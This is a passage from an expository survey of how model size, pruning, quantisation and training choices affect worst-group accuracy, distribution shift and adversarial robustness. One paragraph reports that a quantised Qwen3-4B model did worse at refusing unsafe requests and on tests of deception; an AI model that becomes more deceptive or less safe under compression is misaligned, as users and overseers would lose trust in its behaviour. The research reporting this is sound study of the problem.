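| Balanced set of 224 | Bird | 22 | 89 |

In the balanced set, the background no longer predicts the label, so a model that relied on it would have to memorise half the pictures. The smallest-norm solution now ignores the background completely.

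Sagawa and colleagues found the same reversal. After subsampling, larger models had lower average and worst-group errors on Waterbirds, CelebA and the artificial data. On CelebA, a large network trained on 3.4% of the pictures had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network with reweighting and all the data. Both had an average error of about 11%. A large network thus had the best result even on the measure on which small networks had done better. However, the subsampled network's average error was more than twice that of the largest network under ordinary training, because discarding data also removes useful examples.

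Stronger regularisation also reduced the worst-group error of large reweighted models, but it raised their average error. On Waterbirds, larger models had a lower worst-group error than smaller ones when the penalty on their weights was strong enough. On CelebA, a small network still did best under the strong penalty that the researchers tried, so regularisation does not always remove the harm from size.

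Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that subsampling or reweighting classes and groups matched the best specialised methods and trained faster, so more complicated methods may not be needed. They also found that knowing each example's group mattered more for choosing between trained models than for training them.

### Ordinary training and pretrained networks

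Often nobody has recorded which group each picture belongs to, so a designer cannot reweight or subsample by group. Pham, Chan and colleagues studied this situation in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021), using only ordinary training. They varied the depth and width of several image classifiers and of BERT, a language network, and compared pretrained networks with ones trained from random weights.

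The four tasks were Waterbirds, two tasks from CelebA, and MultiNLI, in which a network classifies one sentence as following from another, contradicting it, or neither. In MultiNLI, words such as "never" are a misleading cue because they often accompany contradictions.

| Starting point | Task | Effect of a larger network on worst-group error |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Waterbirds and MultiNLI | Lower |
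| Pretrained | Both CelebA tasks | Little change |
| Random weights | All tasks | Little change |

On Waterbirds, a pretrained residual network with 152 layers had a worst-group error about 18% lower than one with 18 layers. Pham and colleagues used the same training settings for every size within a series, so tuning each size separately might have changed some of the differences.

The results of Sagawa and colleagues are compatible with those of Pham and colleagues because they mostly apply to different conditions. Sagawa and colleagues found that larger models did worse when the training examples were reweighted, which Pham and colleagues did not try. For ordinary training without a larger pretrained network, both studies found that model size made little difference to performance on the worst group.

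The improvement on Waterbirds and MultiNLI came from enlarging the pretrained network. In their Waterbirds experiments, Sagawa and colleagues left the pretrained network unchanged and added random features to its output. A larger pretrained network may have learned features that describe birds better, which would make the true cue less noisy and leave fewer pictures to memorise. This would fit the memorisation explanation, but Pham and colleagues did not test it and left the role of pretraining to future work.

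Larger pretrained networks were also far from solving the problem. With ordinary training, Pham and colleagues got a worst-group error of about 61% on Waterbirds, compared with about 15% in the published results for group DRO. They recommend larger pretrained networks when the groups are unknown and group DRO when they are known.

LaBonte and colleagues tested balancing the classes but not the groups, which requires only the labels that every training set already has, such as waterbird or landbird. They fine-tuned pretrained image networks with 3.4 to 88 million parameters and versions of BERT with 4 to 109 million. With a suitable balancing method, larger networks generally had a lower worst-group error. The improvement reached 12 percentage points among networks that fitted their training data fully and 40 points among those that did not. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method,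 larger networks did no better or did worse.

The suitable method for balancing the classes depended on which groups were rare. In Waterbirds, landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 3.3 to 1, so discarding landbirds until the classes are equal leaves only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water. This raised the worst-group error. On CelebA the same method helped, because it discarded people without blond hair and kept every blond man. Training more often on pictures from the smaller class discards nothing, but on CelebA it eventually made the worst-group error much higher. LaBonte and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on the few blond men, whose pictures were used repeatedly in training.

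### Classifiers that model the whole input

The studies above changed the size of a classifier or the balance of its data. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, changed what the network learns. A standard classifier estimates the probability of each label y given an input x. A generative classifier learns how likely the input would be under each label, and chooses the label with the highest product:

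$$\hat y=\arg\max_y\ p(x\mid y)\,p(y)$$

Here p(y) is how common the label y is. Once a standard classifier can predict most labels from the background, its loss is low, so further training teaches it little about the bird. A generative classifier has to model the whole picture, including both the bird and the background.

Li and colleagues built image classifiers from diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. To classify a picture, they added noise to it and checked which label helped the model remove that noise most accurately. They compared these classifiers with standard ones on five datasets, without pretraining either group on other labelled data. The table shows test errors.

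| Test | Standard classifier | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 67.8% | 20.6% |
| CelebA, worst group | 49.5% | 30.6% |
| Toxic online comments, worst group | 46.7% | 38.6% |
| Satellite images from a different period, worst region | 72.5% | 64.2% |
| Tissue images from an unfamiliar hospital, average | 21.7% | 9.2% |

The generative image classifiers had 395 million parameters, compared with 26 million for the smallest standard one, so their size might have explained their success. To check this, Li and colleagues enlarged the standard classifier from 50 layers to 101 and 152, trying four learning rates and four strengths of weight decay. The larger versions did no better on Waterbirds or the tissue images. On the satellite images, 101 layers worked better than 50, but 152 brought no further gain. This agrees with Pham and colleagues' results for networks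 without pretraining.

Even the 152-layer network had only about 58 million parameters, so the image experiments do not completely rule out an effect of size. Li and colleagues made a closer comparison on the comments, where they trained a standard and a generative classifier with the same architecture and number of parameters. The generative classifier had a lower worst-group error than the standard one (38.6% compared with 64.3%) but a much higher average error (20.2% compared with 8.6%).

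Li and colleagues also varied the size of the generative classifiers. Larger ones did significantly better on the satellite images and the comments, both on familiar kinds of data and under distribution shift. On the tissue images, a smaller model did significantly better on images from the unfamiliar hospital than one 5.5 times its size. The researchers attribute this to overfitting on limited training data, although they describe the results on this dataset as noisy. The image models also had to process about 100 noisy copies of a picture for each possible label, which Li and colleagues consider too slow for practical use.

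## Removing weights from large trained networks

Most of the small networks discussed so far were small from the start of training. Engineers can also train a large network and then delete most of its weights, which is called pruning. Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022) write in *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization* that pruning can often remove 80 to 90% of the weights without raising the test error.

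The most common method is magnitude pruning. *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (2015) describes it in three steps:

1. Train the full network to find out which connections matter.
2. Delete every weight whose absolute value is below a threshold.
3. Retrain the remaining weights. Without this step, accuracy suffers significantly.

Sparsity is the share of weights deleted. If a network had only the weights 0.9, −0.4, 0.3, 0.05 and −0.02, pruning it to 40% sparsity would delete the last two. Engineers often prune gradually, for example deleting 20% of the remaining weights in each round. After 11 rounds, 0.8^11 or about 8.6% of the weights are left, and the network has been trained 12 times, including once before any pruning. *Dimensionality Reduced Training by Pruning and Freezing* (2022) also gives 12 as the number of trainings needed to reach 90% sparsity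 this way.

Pruning a large network tests the claim differently from training a small one, because the pruned network inherits what the large one learned. In *Lost in Pruning*, Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021) found evidence of this inheritance. For each test picture, they kept only the 10% of pixels that mattered most to the original network's classification. Pruned copies of that network could still classify the picture confidently, but a separately trained network of the same design could not. A good pruned network therefore shows that a few weights can store a good solution, but not that training a small network would find one. The same issue applies to the small policies that copied a large one on the Cassie robot.

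### Lottery tickets

Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, asked whether a pruned network could have learned the task alone. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Give a large network random weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Delete the smallest weights and record which connections survive. This record is called a mask.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their saved starting values and train the sparse network by itself.

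They usually repeated steps 2 to 4, deleting more weights each time. They hypothesised that a large random network contains a much smaller one, called a "winning ticket", that can be trained to match the full network's test accuracy in no more steps.

"The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" reports pruning a network with 266,000 weights that was trained on handwritten digits. Test accuracy rose by about 0.3 percentage points when 13.5% of the weights were left, and fell back to the original level at 3.6%. Both the full and the pruned networks fitted the training data perfectly by the end of training, so pruning narrowed the generalisation gap. The gains were larger for three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, where the best pruned networks scored 3.3 to 3.5 points higher than the full ones. Pruning also improved networks that already used dropout, by 2.3 to 4.7 points.

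Frankle and Carbin then kept the masks but gave the surviving connections new random weights. On the digits, these networks became less accurate than the original once only 21% of the weights were left, whereas the winning tickets did so only at 2.9%. Both kinds of network had the same connections, so small size alone cannot explain the tickets' success. On two of the convolutional networks, however, moderate pruning maintained or improved accuracy even with new random weights, so the choice of connections may help too.

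The original procedure did not work on larger networks. *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) found no winning tickets on ImageNet when it reset the weights to their starting values. Resetting them to the values they had after 3.5 to 6.6% of training gave networks 50 to 70% smaller with no loss of accuracy. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) likewise found that in larger settings the full network had to train for some steps first.

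Maene, Li and Moens (2021), in *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, showed that large networks can be rewound to their starting weights if the training method is stable enough. They also found strong evidence that the pruned networks, or tickets, retrain to the same regions of parameter space as before, and concluded that nobody could have found the existing tickets without first training the full network. So even a ticket with its original random weights retains information from the large network through the mask, which determines which weights are kept.

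### Longer training and fewer weights

Pruning has traditionally been thought to help because a network with fewer weights overfits less. But repeated pruning also involves much more training. Jin and colleagues used two controls to separate these effects. In one, they trained the full network for as long as the pruned one, with the same learning-rate schedule, but without removing any weights. In the other, they trained a narrower network for the ordinary time. They tested image classifiers with correct labels and with some labels replaced by wrong ones, and ran each experiment three times.

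| Procedure | All original labels | Some labels made wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prune to the best sparsity | Lower test error than the original network | Lower test error on 11 of 13 tests, equal on 2 |
| Train longer, remove nothing | As good as pruning or better | Worse than pruning on 9 of 13 tests |
| Use a narrower network | Worse than pruning on 4 of 5 tests | At most 2.1 points worse than pruning |

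With the original labels, longer training was enough to produce the whole benefit. At the best sparsity, the pruned networks also had a lower training loss than the originals. If pruning had helped by reducing overfitting, their training loss should have been higher.

Removing weights did matter when labels were wrong. On CIFAR-10 with 60% of the labels wrong, pruning reduced the test error of VGG-16, a convolutional network with 16 layers, by 34.6 points. The full network fitted the wrong labels almost as closely as the correct ones, while the pruned network fitted the wrong labels much less closely. Narrower networks showed a similar benefit without pruning, so this part of the effect seems to come from size. This result also fits Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that wrong labels make the peak in double descent much higher.

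### Accuracy by class and by picture

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, looked for losses that average accuracy can hide. They trained 30 residual networks on ImageNet at each level of sparsity, gradually deleting the smallest weights during training. They counted the classes whose accuracy changed significantly more or less than average accuracy did. They also counted how many of the 50,000 test pictures had a different most common answer among the pruned networks than among the unpruned ones.

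| Weights removed | Accuracy | Classes affected, out of 1,000 | Pictures with a different answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.5% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 |

The counts at low sparsity mean little because the significance test had a 5% threshold, so chance alone would flag about 50 classes. Storing the weights with 16 bits instead of 32 left accuracy almost unchanged but gave 58 affected classes and 2,019 different answers. At 70 and 90% sparsity, the counts are much too high to be explained by chance. Some classes improved relative to the average, but the losses were larger and more concentrated than the gains.

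The pictures whose answers changed after pruning were difficult. The unpruned network correctly classified only 40% of those affected at 90% sparsity. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe a sample of 1,230 pictures. About 44% of the affected pictures required a choice between very similar classes, such as two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the others. Abstract depictions such as cartoons and sculptures were also more common among them. The researchers conclude that pruning impairs accuracy on rare and unusual examples. However, 20% of the affected pictures had a wrong or inadequate label, and 59% showed several objects, so not every changed answer was a real mistake.

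They also tested the pruned networks on two collections of harder pictures. ImageNet-C contains ordinary test pictures with added blur, fog, noise or other corruptions. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unaltered photographs that its creators chose because classifiers get them wrong. The table shows accuracy on some of these tests.

| Test pictures | No weights removed | 70% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
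| Ordinary | 76.7% | 75.0% | 72.6% |
| Changed brightness | 69.5% | 67.5% | 64.1% |
| Fog | 56.2% | 54.5% | 50.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 45.4% | 42.0% | 32.9% |
| Impulse noise | 42.2% | 37.9% | 25.3% |
| ImageNet-A | 0.89% | 0.51% | 0.36% |

Accuracy fell on every corruption as sparsity increased. At 90% sparsity, the networks lost 4.1 percentage points on ordinary pictures, 4 to 6 points on nine of the twelve listed corruptions, and 13 to 17 points on the other three, which add random noise. On ImageNet-A, the number of correct answers fell from about 67 to 27 out of 7,500, which is a relative drop of 60% but an absolute drop of only about half a percentage point.

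### How much pruning corrupted pictures allow

Liebenwein and colleagues asked how far a network can shrink before it loses accuracy, and whether the limit is the same on corrupted pictures. They define a network's prune potential on a type of data D as

$$P(D)=\max\big\{\text{sparsity}:\ \text{error}_{\text{pruned}}(D)-\text{error}_{\text{original}}(D)\le 0.5\ \text{points}\big\}$$

They calculated it separately for each type of corruption and then took the average. These are some of the results for pruning individual weights:

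| Network | Ordinary test pictures | Corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Residual, 20 layers (CIFAR-10) | 84.9% | 66.7% |
| VGG16 (CIFAR-10) | 98.0% | 80.9% |
| Wide residual, 16 layers (CIFAR-10) | 98.0% | 95.7% |
| Residual, 18 layers (ImageNet) | 85.8% | 63.6% |

VGG16 needed only 2% of its weights to stay within half a point of its original accuracy on ordinary pictures, but about 19% on average on corrupted ones. Random noise was the hardest case, as in Hooker and colleagues' tests. Under some kinds of noise, nearly any pruning harmed the 20-layer network. Even so, averaged over the corruptions, pruning individual weights added at most about two points more error than it did on ordinary pictures.

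Pruning individual weights saves storage but adds little speed, because ordinary hardware is built to multiply whole blocks of numbers. To make a network faster, engineers usually remove whole filters, the small grids of weights that detect features. A network pruned this way has to keep more of its weights than one pruned weight by weight. The 20-layer network could lose only 65% of its weights through filter pruning on ordinary pictures and 55% on corrupted ones.

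Liebenwein and colleagues restored much of the lost robustness by including corrupted pictures in training and retraining, and the 20-layer network could again lose about 85% of its weights. Some corruptions left out of training still caused problems, even though they were broadly similar to those included. The researchers suggest that large networks benefit from naturally tending towards simpler solutions, and that pruning weakens this tendency while varied training data can partly replace it. They advise against pruning a network that may be used in unexpected conditions.

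### Pruning methods that improve robustness

In *A Winning Hand*, Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021) argue that these losses come from unsuitable pruning methods. They compared six methods on five convolutional networks, removing between 50 and 95% of the weights. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10-C, a version with 15 kinds of corruption.

| Method | Procedure | Accuracy on corrupted pictures, compared with the full network |
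|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Prune once after training, then retrain briefly | Lower, especially at high sparsity |
| Gradual pruning | Delete weights throughout training | Lower, especially at high sparsity |
| Weight rewinding | Prune in rounds, resetting weights to early values | Moderately higher |
| Learning-rate rewinding | Prune in rounds, keeping trained weights but restarting the learning-rate schedule | Moderately higher |
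| Edge-popup and biprop | Leave random weights untrained and search for the ones to delete | Higher, with the largest gains |

The two rewinding methods are closely related. *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2022) found that masks from learning-rate rewinding work equally well when the weights are reset to their early values. Edge-popup and biprop gave the largest gains in robustness, sometimes with slightly lower accuracy on ordinary images. At high sparsity, both methods did better when the starting network was larger.

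Hooker and colleagues used gradual pruning, so their losses agree with this table. But Liebenwein and colleagues still found harm when they restarted the full learning-rate schedule after each round, which is essentially learning-rate rewinding. Diffenderfer and colleagues suggest that the starting network has to be large enough. In Liebenwein and colleagues' results, the wide residual network fits this explanation because it lost almost none of its prune potential, but VGG16 is also large and lost much more.

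The two studies also measured robustness differently. If pruning raised accuracy by 3 points on ten corruptions and lowered it by 2 points on the other five, average accuracy would rise by 1.3 points, and Diffenderfer and colleagues would count an improvement. Liebenwein and colleagues would count five failures, because they assess each corruption separately and don't count gains.

The difference between the methods appeared even without special training data, but such data did add to the gains. Diffenderfer and colleagues also trained networks with AugMix, which blends randomly altered copies of each picture. A wide residual network trained with AugMix and pruned with learning-rate rewinding scored 91.2% on the corrupted pictures with 96% of its weights removed, over two points better than an unpruned network of a smaller design also trained with AugMix. Pruning a larger network can give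 better results than training a smaller one, though here the architectures differed too.

The length of training makes it difficult to credit the rewinding methods' gains to sparsity. If one full training takes T steps and each of n rounds returns to step r, the total is

$$(n+1)T-nr$$

For the larger networks, T was 160 passes over the data and r was about 13. Reaching 90% sparsity takes 11 rounds, or about 1,780 passes, compared with 160 for the uncompressed network. Jin and colleagues' control showed that longer training alone can explain better accuracy on ordinary pictures. Running the same control on corrupted pictures would show whether longer training also explains the gain in robustness.

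Longer weight training can't explain the results of edge-popup and biprop, which never adjust the weights. For some of the plainer networks, however, all the pruned versions were trained with weight decay, unlike the uncompressed ones. That difference can't fully explain the results, since fine-tuning and gradual pruning also used weight decay and still reduced robustness. Diffenderfer and colleagues say it is unclear why only some methods help.

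### Quantised networks and language models

Quantisation keeps every weight but stores it with fewer bits. Hooker and colleagues converted their ImageNet networks from 32 to 8 bits, which cuts the memory for the weights to a quarter but leaves each weight only 256 possible values. In the better of two versions, accuracy fell by 0.2 points and 119 classes changed significantly. Removing 70% of the weights saves slightly less memory at best, but it affected 372 classes. For the same saving, quantisation seems to do less damage to particular classes.

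Language models also show uneven losses. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters, before and after quantisation reduced its weights from 16 bits each to 4, or from roughly 8 gigabytes to 2 in total. The compressed model did worse at following instructions, refusing unsafe requests and on tests of deception, while its performance in other areas stayed stable. This is only indirect evidence about distribution shift, because the study compared different abilities rather than the same task under familiar and changed conditions. It does show that a quantised model can keep its score in one area and get worse in others.

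### Random sparsity in reinforcement learning

If weights are removed before training, the smaller network cannot inherit anything the larger one learned. Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, deleting randomly chosen weights once and never restoring them. They used SimBa, an architecture that already includes layer normalisation and residual connections, on four difficult tasks with simulated bodies, such as making a humanoid walk and a dog run.

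Ordinary SimBa networks got worse as they grew beyond about 17 million parameters, but sparse ones continued to improve. In a network with 109 million parameters, returns rose as sparsity increased from 10 to 90%, reaching up to 40% above those of the full network. The default network, with 4.5 million parameters, gained a little from low sparsity but did much worse at high sparsity.

At 90% sparsity, the large network still had about 11 million trainable weights, over twice as many as the full default network. Ma and colleagues also compared networks with equal numbers of trainable weights, and the larger sparse networks did better than the smaller full ones. Spreading the same number of weights over more units therefore helped, and a designer who chose a smaller full network would miss that benefit.

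The benefit seems to come from easier training. Large full networks showed signs of plasticity loss (the gradual loss of the ability to learn), which sparse ones largely avoided. Resetting the networks during training, a known remedy for this problem, greatly improved the large full networks but did not help the sparse ones. Ma and colleagues measured returns on the tasks the agents trained on, so their results do not show whether sparse policies overfit less or cope better with changed conditions.

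## Larger models under changed conditions and deliberate attack

Many pruned networks lost accuracy on ordinary pictures as well as corrupted ones, which makes it hard to tell a loss of robustness from a general loss of ability. Comparisons between small and large models have the same problem. A larger model is often more accurate under ordinary conditions, so its lead under changed conditions may only reflect that higher accuracy.

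### How ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy under shift

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared models' accuracy on new data from the training source with their accuracy on data from a different source. It covered more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern convolutional networks.

They compared the two accuracies after applying the probit transform, Φ⁻¹, which replaces an accuracy with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% about 2. On this scale, many of the results lay close to a straight line. The table gives R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

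| Training data | Shifted test data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A re-creation of the CIFAR-10 test set | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | A re-creation of the ImageNet test set | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | Cameras in new places | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, models without pretraining | Cameras in new places | 0.536 |

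Miller and colleagues then varied the size, regularisation and training settings of several families of CIFAR-10 models. These changes, like longer training and more data from the same source, moved the models along the line but not away from it. On this kind of shift, enlarging a model therefore helps to the extent that it raises ordinary accuracy, and shrinking a model brings no extra protection.

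A simple mathematical model shows how such a line can arise. Imagine two classes of data points that form round clouds in d dimensions. A shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and also moves their centres in a random direction. For any linear classifier that does not depend on that direction,

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy})\approx\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{ordinary accuracy})$$

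In many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the one direction the classifier uses, so the random movement hardly matters. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. The number of parameters does not appear in the formula because the prediction can be made from ordinary accuracy alone.

The linear relationship does not hold for some shifts. On pictures of tissue from an unfamiliar hospital, models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance level) to 95%. This variation is a reason for caution about Li, Kumar and Pathak's finding that a smaller generative classifier did better than a larger one on similar images. The relationship also weakened when Miller and colleagues added independent noise to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 pictures, with an R² of 0.44. R² rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same correlations between pixels as the pictures,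 which fits their mathematical model.

Pretraining raised both accuracies. Models pretrained on ImageNet stayed on the usual line for CIFAR-10 and the satellite images but followed a different one for the wildlife photographs. The researchers suggest that ImageNet's more varied camera angles may have helped the models handle images from new cameras.

### Effective robustness

If most models lie on a line, a robust one is a model that lies above it. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* calls the distance above the line effective robustness:

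$$\text{effective robustness}(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\big)$$

The function β gives the line's predicted shifted accuracy for a model with a given ordinary accuracy. Suppose a shift multiplies the probit-transformed accuracy by 0.7. A model with 80% ordinary accuracy has a transformed value of 0.84, which falls to 0.59, corresponding to 72% accuracy under the shift. The table applies this line to two invented networks.

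| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Predicted under shift | Measured under shift | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 80% | 72% | 72% | 0 |
| Large | 90% | 82% | 82% | 0 |

The large network scores 10 points higher under the shift, but its ordinary accuracy fully accounts for that lead, so it is no more robust in this sense. If the designer retrained the small network on more varied pictures and it reached 76% under the shift with the same ordinary accuracy, its effective robustness would be 4 points. It would then be more robust than the large network but still make more mistakes. The large network is the better choice for someone who only needs the best score under the new conditions, while effective robustness matters to someone who wants to know why that network scored higher.

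The study applied this measure to 204 ImageNet classifiers. Changing the architecture added little robustness beyond the effect of higher ordinary accuracy. Only more varied training data helped on several natural shifts, and the benefit was small and unreliable. On the re-created ImageNet test set, a residual network trained on 11,000 image classes instead of 1,000 gained 2.1 points of effective robustness, and networks trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5. A residual network trained on 300 million images from another collection had an effective robustness of −0.23 points.

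A model can also score worse despite having high effective robustness. On a test that used the most difficult of several neighbouring video frames, models trained to resist attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But the 50-layer residual networks among them scored on average 8.5 points lower on those frames than the same network without such training.

### Recent comparisons across model sizes

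Research on search engines has compared models that differ mainly in size. In dense retrieval, a network converts a query and each passage of text into lists of numbers, then ranks the passages by how well their numbers match the query's. Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval*, trained versions of BERT with 0.5 million to over 80 million parameters on English web searches, then tested them without further training on 18 datasets from other fields and tasks. They also ran a similar experiment in Chinese.

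Larger models did better on both familiar and unfamiliar searches. The researchers fitted the results with a power law:

$$L(f)=\left(\frac{M}{|f|}\right)^{\mu}+\delta$$

L is the loss, |f| is the number of parameters outside the vocabulary tables, and δ is the loss that would remain however large the model became. The exponent μ sets how quickly the rest, the reducible loss, falls as the model grows. In a fit that combined model size with the amount of data, μ was 0.38 for familiar searches and 0.10 for robustness. With ample data, a model ten times larger would remove about 58% of the reducible loss on familiar searches but only about 21% in the robustness tests. Those tests averaged results on unfamiliar searches and deliberately altered passages, but results on unfamiliar searches alone also improved more slowly than those on familiar searches.

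Extra training data helped more with unfamiliar searches than with familiar ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that varied examples make the model's decisions more stable, and that extra parameters may add weak points that partly offset their benefit, but they tested neither explanation. They also used their formulas to predict performance under a fixed budget of $5,000 or $10,000, where a larger model leaves less money for data. In these predictions, robustness began to decline at a smaller model size than ordinary performance did.

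They estimate that improving both kinds of performance by 10% over a leading 7-billion-parameter system would take about 175 billion parameters and ten times the data. This more distant forecast deserves less weight because it extends the fitted curves to models roughly 2,000 times larger than any they trained.

Size mattered less among specialised medical models. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) tested twelve networks pretrained on microscope images of tissue and two ordinary residual networks. They kept each network fixed and trained only a linear classifier on its output, usually to recognise tumours. For each of eleven realistic disturbances, such as blur or a change in staining, they searched within set limits for the version that harmed the classifier most. Parameter count correlated only weakly with robustness (0.15 to 0.55, depending on the dataset),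 and the gains levelled off beyond about 300 to 600 million parameters.

They also sorted the images into five groups of similar pictures, trained on four and tested on the fifth, so the test data differed more from the training data than in a random split. The correlation between model size and accuracy was again weak, at 0.22, and could have arisen by chance. The largest models did slightly worse than medium-sized ones, though the confidence interval for the decline extended to zero.

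Yajnik and colleagues conclude that training data and design now matter more than parameter count. Their evidence is consistent with this, but the twelve models came from different developers and differed in design and training images as well as size. A billion-parameter model might have done better if it had trained on the same images as the best medium-sized one. The study shows that parameter count is a poor guide when choosing among existing models, but not that adding parameters has stopped helping.

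*Lost in the Noise* (2026) made a cleaner comparison by staying within one family of language models, Qwen3, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. It added distracting material to prompts and measured how much performance fell. Larger models generally lost less, but apart from a jump between 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gains were modest, and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models performed almost identically.

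*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared image models from many sources and found a steeper trend. In its fitted formula, each tenfold increase in parameters lowers the rate of successful disturbances by about 13 percentage points. That rate is an average across random changes, masks, added objects, image corruptions and artistic versions of familiar objects, so despite the paper's title it covers much more than deliberate attack. Like the medical comparison, the study includes models trained on different data.

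In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to increase effects such as snow gradually over five levels. The ranking of more than 40 classifiers depended on both the type of change and its severity, so a comparison between a small and a large model might come out differently in heavy snow than in light snow.

### Variation between training runs

Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, use "robustness" to mean how little a model's score varies when its training is repeated with different random numbers. A model can score consistently between runs and still fail on unfamiliar data every time, so their results are not direct evidence about distribution shift.

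The researchers trained image classifiers and forecasting models in 186 configurations, 100 times each. Size had no systematic effect on consistency. Larger image classifiers produced fewer outliers than smaller ones, but their scores were just as spread out. Smaller forecasting models had less spread but more extreme failures. Many other comparisons of size use only one to five runs per model, so they can easily miss a rare failure or make a lucky run look like an advantage of one size.

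### Training against attacks

An attacker uses knowledge of the model to choose the direction in which to change its input, so the reasoning behind Miller and colleagues' line no longer applies. For a linear classifier with 10,000 inputs and a weight vector of length 1, a random change of length 1 typically moves the output by about 0.01, because only a small part of the change lies along the weight vector. An attacker who puts the whole change in that direction moves the output by 1, about 100 times as much.

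The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked examples with their correct labels. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) expresses this as a problem with two competing parts:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell(\theta;\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The inner part finds the change δ, no larger than ε, that most increases the loss on example x with label y. The outer part adjusts the parameters θ to reduce that worst-case loss. A defended classifier has to give the correct label throughout a small region around each training picture, not just for the picture itself. This can require a more complicated boundary between the classes than an ordinary classifier needs.

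The experiments are consistent with this reasoning. The smallest networks learned nothing meaningful when trained against a strong attack, and small networks that gained some protection lost ordinary accuracy in exchange. The worst-case training loss fell as the networks were widened. On handwritten digits, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10%, the level of guessing, to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters, and reached about 95% at 3 million. Bubeck and Sellke later read these figures from the published graph.

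Extra capacity protected networks less reliably when they were not trained to resist attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) varied the size of an image classifier and measured its accuracy on attacked pictures as a fraction of its accuracy on ordinary ones. Without adversarial training, a medium-sized network had the highest ratio, and the researchers suggest that larger networks may have overfitted in some way. With adversarial training, the ratio rose consistently with size. At twice the normal size it came close to 1, but only against simple attacks that change the picture in one step. The 2017 experiments showed that a network trained on such attacks can overfit to them, so a classifier with a ratio near 1 may still fail against a more persistent attacker.

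### The Bubeck–Sellke theorem

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that under certain conditions a small model cannot fit noisy data smoothly. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number L for which

$$|f(x)-f(x')|\le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs. If L is 1, changing the input by 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.1. If L is 10, some change of about that size could move the output by almost 1, enough to take it from a clear answer to complete uncertainty when the labels are −1 and 1.

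The theorem concerns models with p parameters and n independent training examples, each with d input values and a label between −1 and 1. It has three main assumptions:

1. The labels contain noise, with an average variance σ² greater than zero.
2. The parameters are not enormous, and a small change in them makes only a small change in the function.
3. The inputs satisfy a condition called isoperimetry, or come from a mixture of sources that do. Isoperimetry means that a smooth function of the inputs is close to its average value for almost all of them. Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a sphere have this property.

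With high probability, every model that brings its average squared training error down to σ² − ε or lower then satisfies

$$\text{Lip}(f)\ \ge\ \widetilde{\Omega}\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}\right)$$

Ω̃ means that the formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. An error below σ² implies that the model has fitted some of the noise, as many large networks do.

With 1,000 examples of 100 input values each, nd is 100,000. If we ignore the constants and the factor ε/σ, a model with 1,000 parameters must have a Lipschitz constant of at least √(100,000/1,000) = 10. With 100,000 parameters, the minimum falls to 1. Fitting the examples takes roughly as many parameters as there are examples, and fitting them smoothly takes about d times as many.

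### Why smooth fitting needs more parameters

The proof rests on how unlikely it is that any one smooth function would match random labels. Isoperimetry gives this inequality, where c is a constant that depends on the inputs:

$$\Pr\big(|f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f]|\ge t\big)\le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2cL^2}\right)$$

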